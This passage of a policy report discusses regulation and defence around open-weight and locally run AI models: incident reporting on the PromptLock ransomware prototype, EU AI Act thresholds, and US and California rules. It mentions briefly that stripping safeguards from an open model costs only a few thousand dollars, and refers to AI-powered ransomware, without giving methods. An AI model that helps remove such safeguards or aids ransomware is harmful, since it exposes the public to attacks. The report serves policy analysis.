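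Incident reporting has a different weakness, because victims may never learn that a local model was involved. *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), an entry in the OECD's public database of AI incidents, covers PromptLock and makes clear that nobody was harmed. Such a database can spread warnings, but anyone who counts its entries has to separate demonstrations from attacks. Security companies that examine victims' systems could provide better evidence by stating whether a model ran locally or on a hosted service. The published accounts of the Korean attacks leave this unclear.

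Defenders can also make attacks less likely to succeed, whichever model the attacker uses. The 2026 safety report recommends strengthening critical infrastructure, as IISD notes. After the Korean attacks, regulators reviewed 555 financial firms and found security deficiencies at 130 of them. Fixing these would also help against attackers who do not use AI, and would not require reading anyone's private prompts. Since May 2026, American platforms have had to remove sexual images shared without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request, which they can do without knowing who made them or how.

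### What the law requires of developers

The EU's AI Act sets rules for developers of general-purpose models, including developers outside the EU who offer their models there. They normally have to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The first two duties do not apply if a developer releases the weights under a genuinely free and open-source licence.

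The exemption does not cover models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes this when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can add other models. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

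Models for phones and laptops usually fall well below the threshold. A common estimate of training effort is

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Meta used roughly 7 × 10²³ operations to train Llama-3.1-8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which is about a fourteenth of the threshold. Model size is a sensible rough guide to hacking ability, but a poor guide to whether an image model can produce images of abuse.

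The Act also does little about changes made to a model after its release. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's model costs a few thousand dollars, which pays for far less computing than that. Criminal law still applies to what the person does with the modified model.

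In the United States, federal AI policy is mostly voluntary for developers. The White House's August 2026 framework relies on their cooperation and leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Zhipu is on a Commerce Department list that restricts what American companies can export to it, but the listing does not stop anyone from downloading its models.

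Since January 2026, California has gone further by requiring developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish certain safety information before release and report critical safety incidents to the state. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law does not exempt open-weight models, but its threshold is ten times the EU's, so it covers even fewer of the models that people run at home. A developer can report only the incidents it knows about, and with an open-weight model it may learn of them only from victims or the press.
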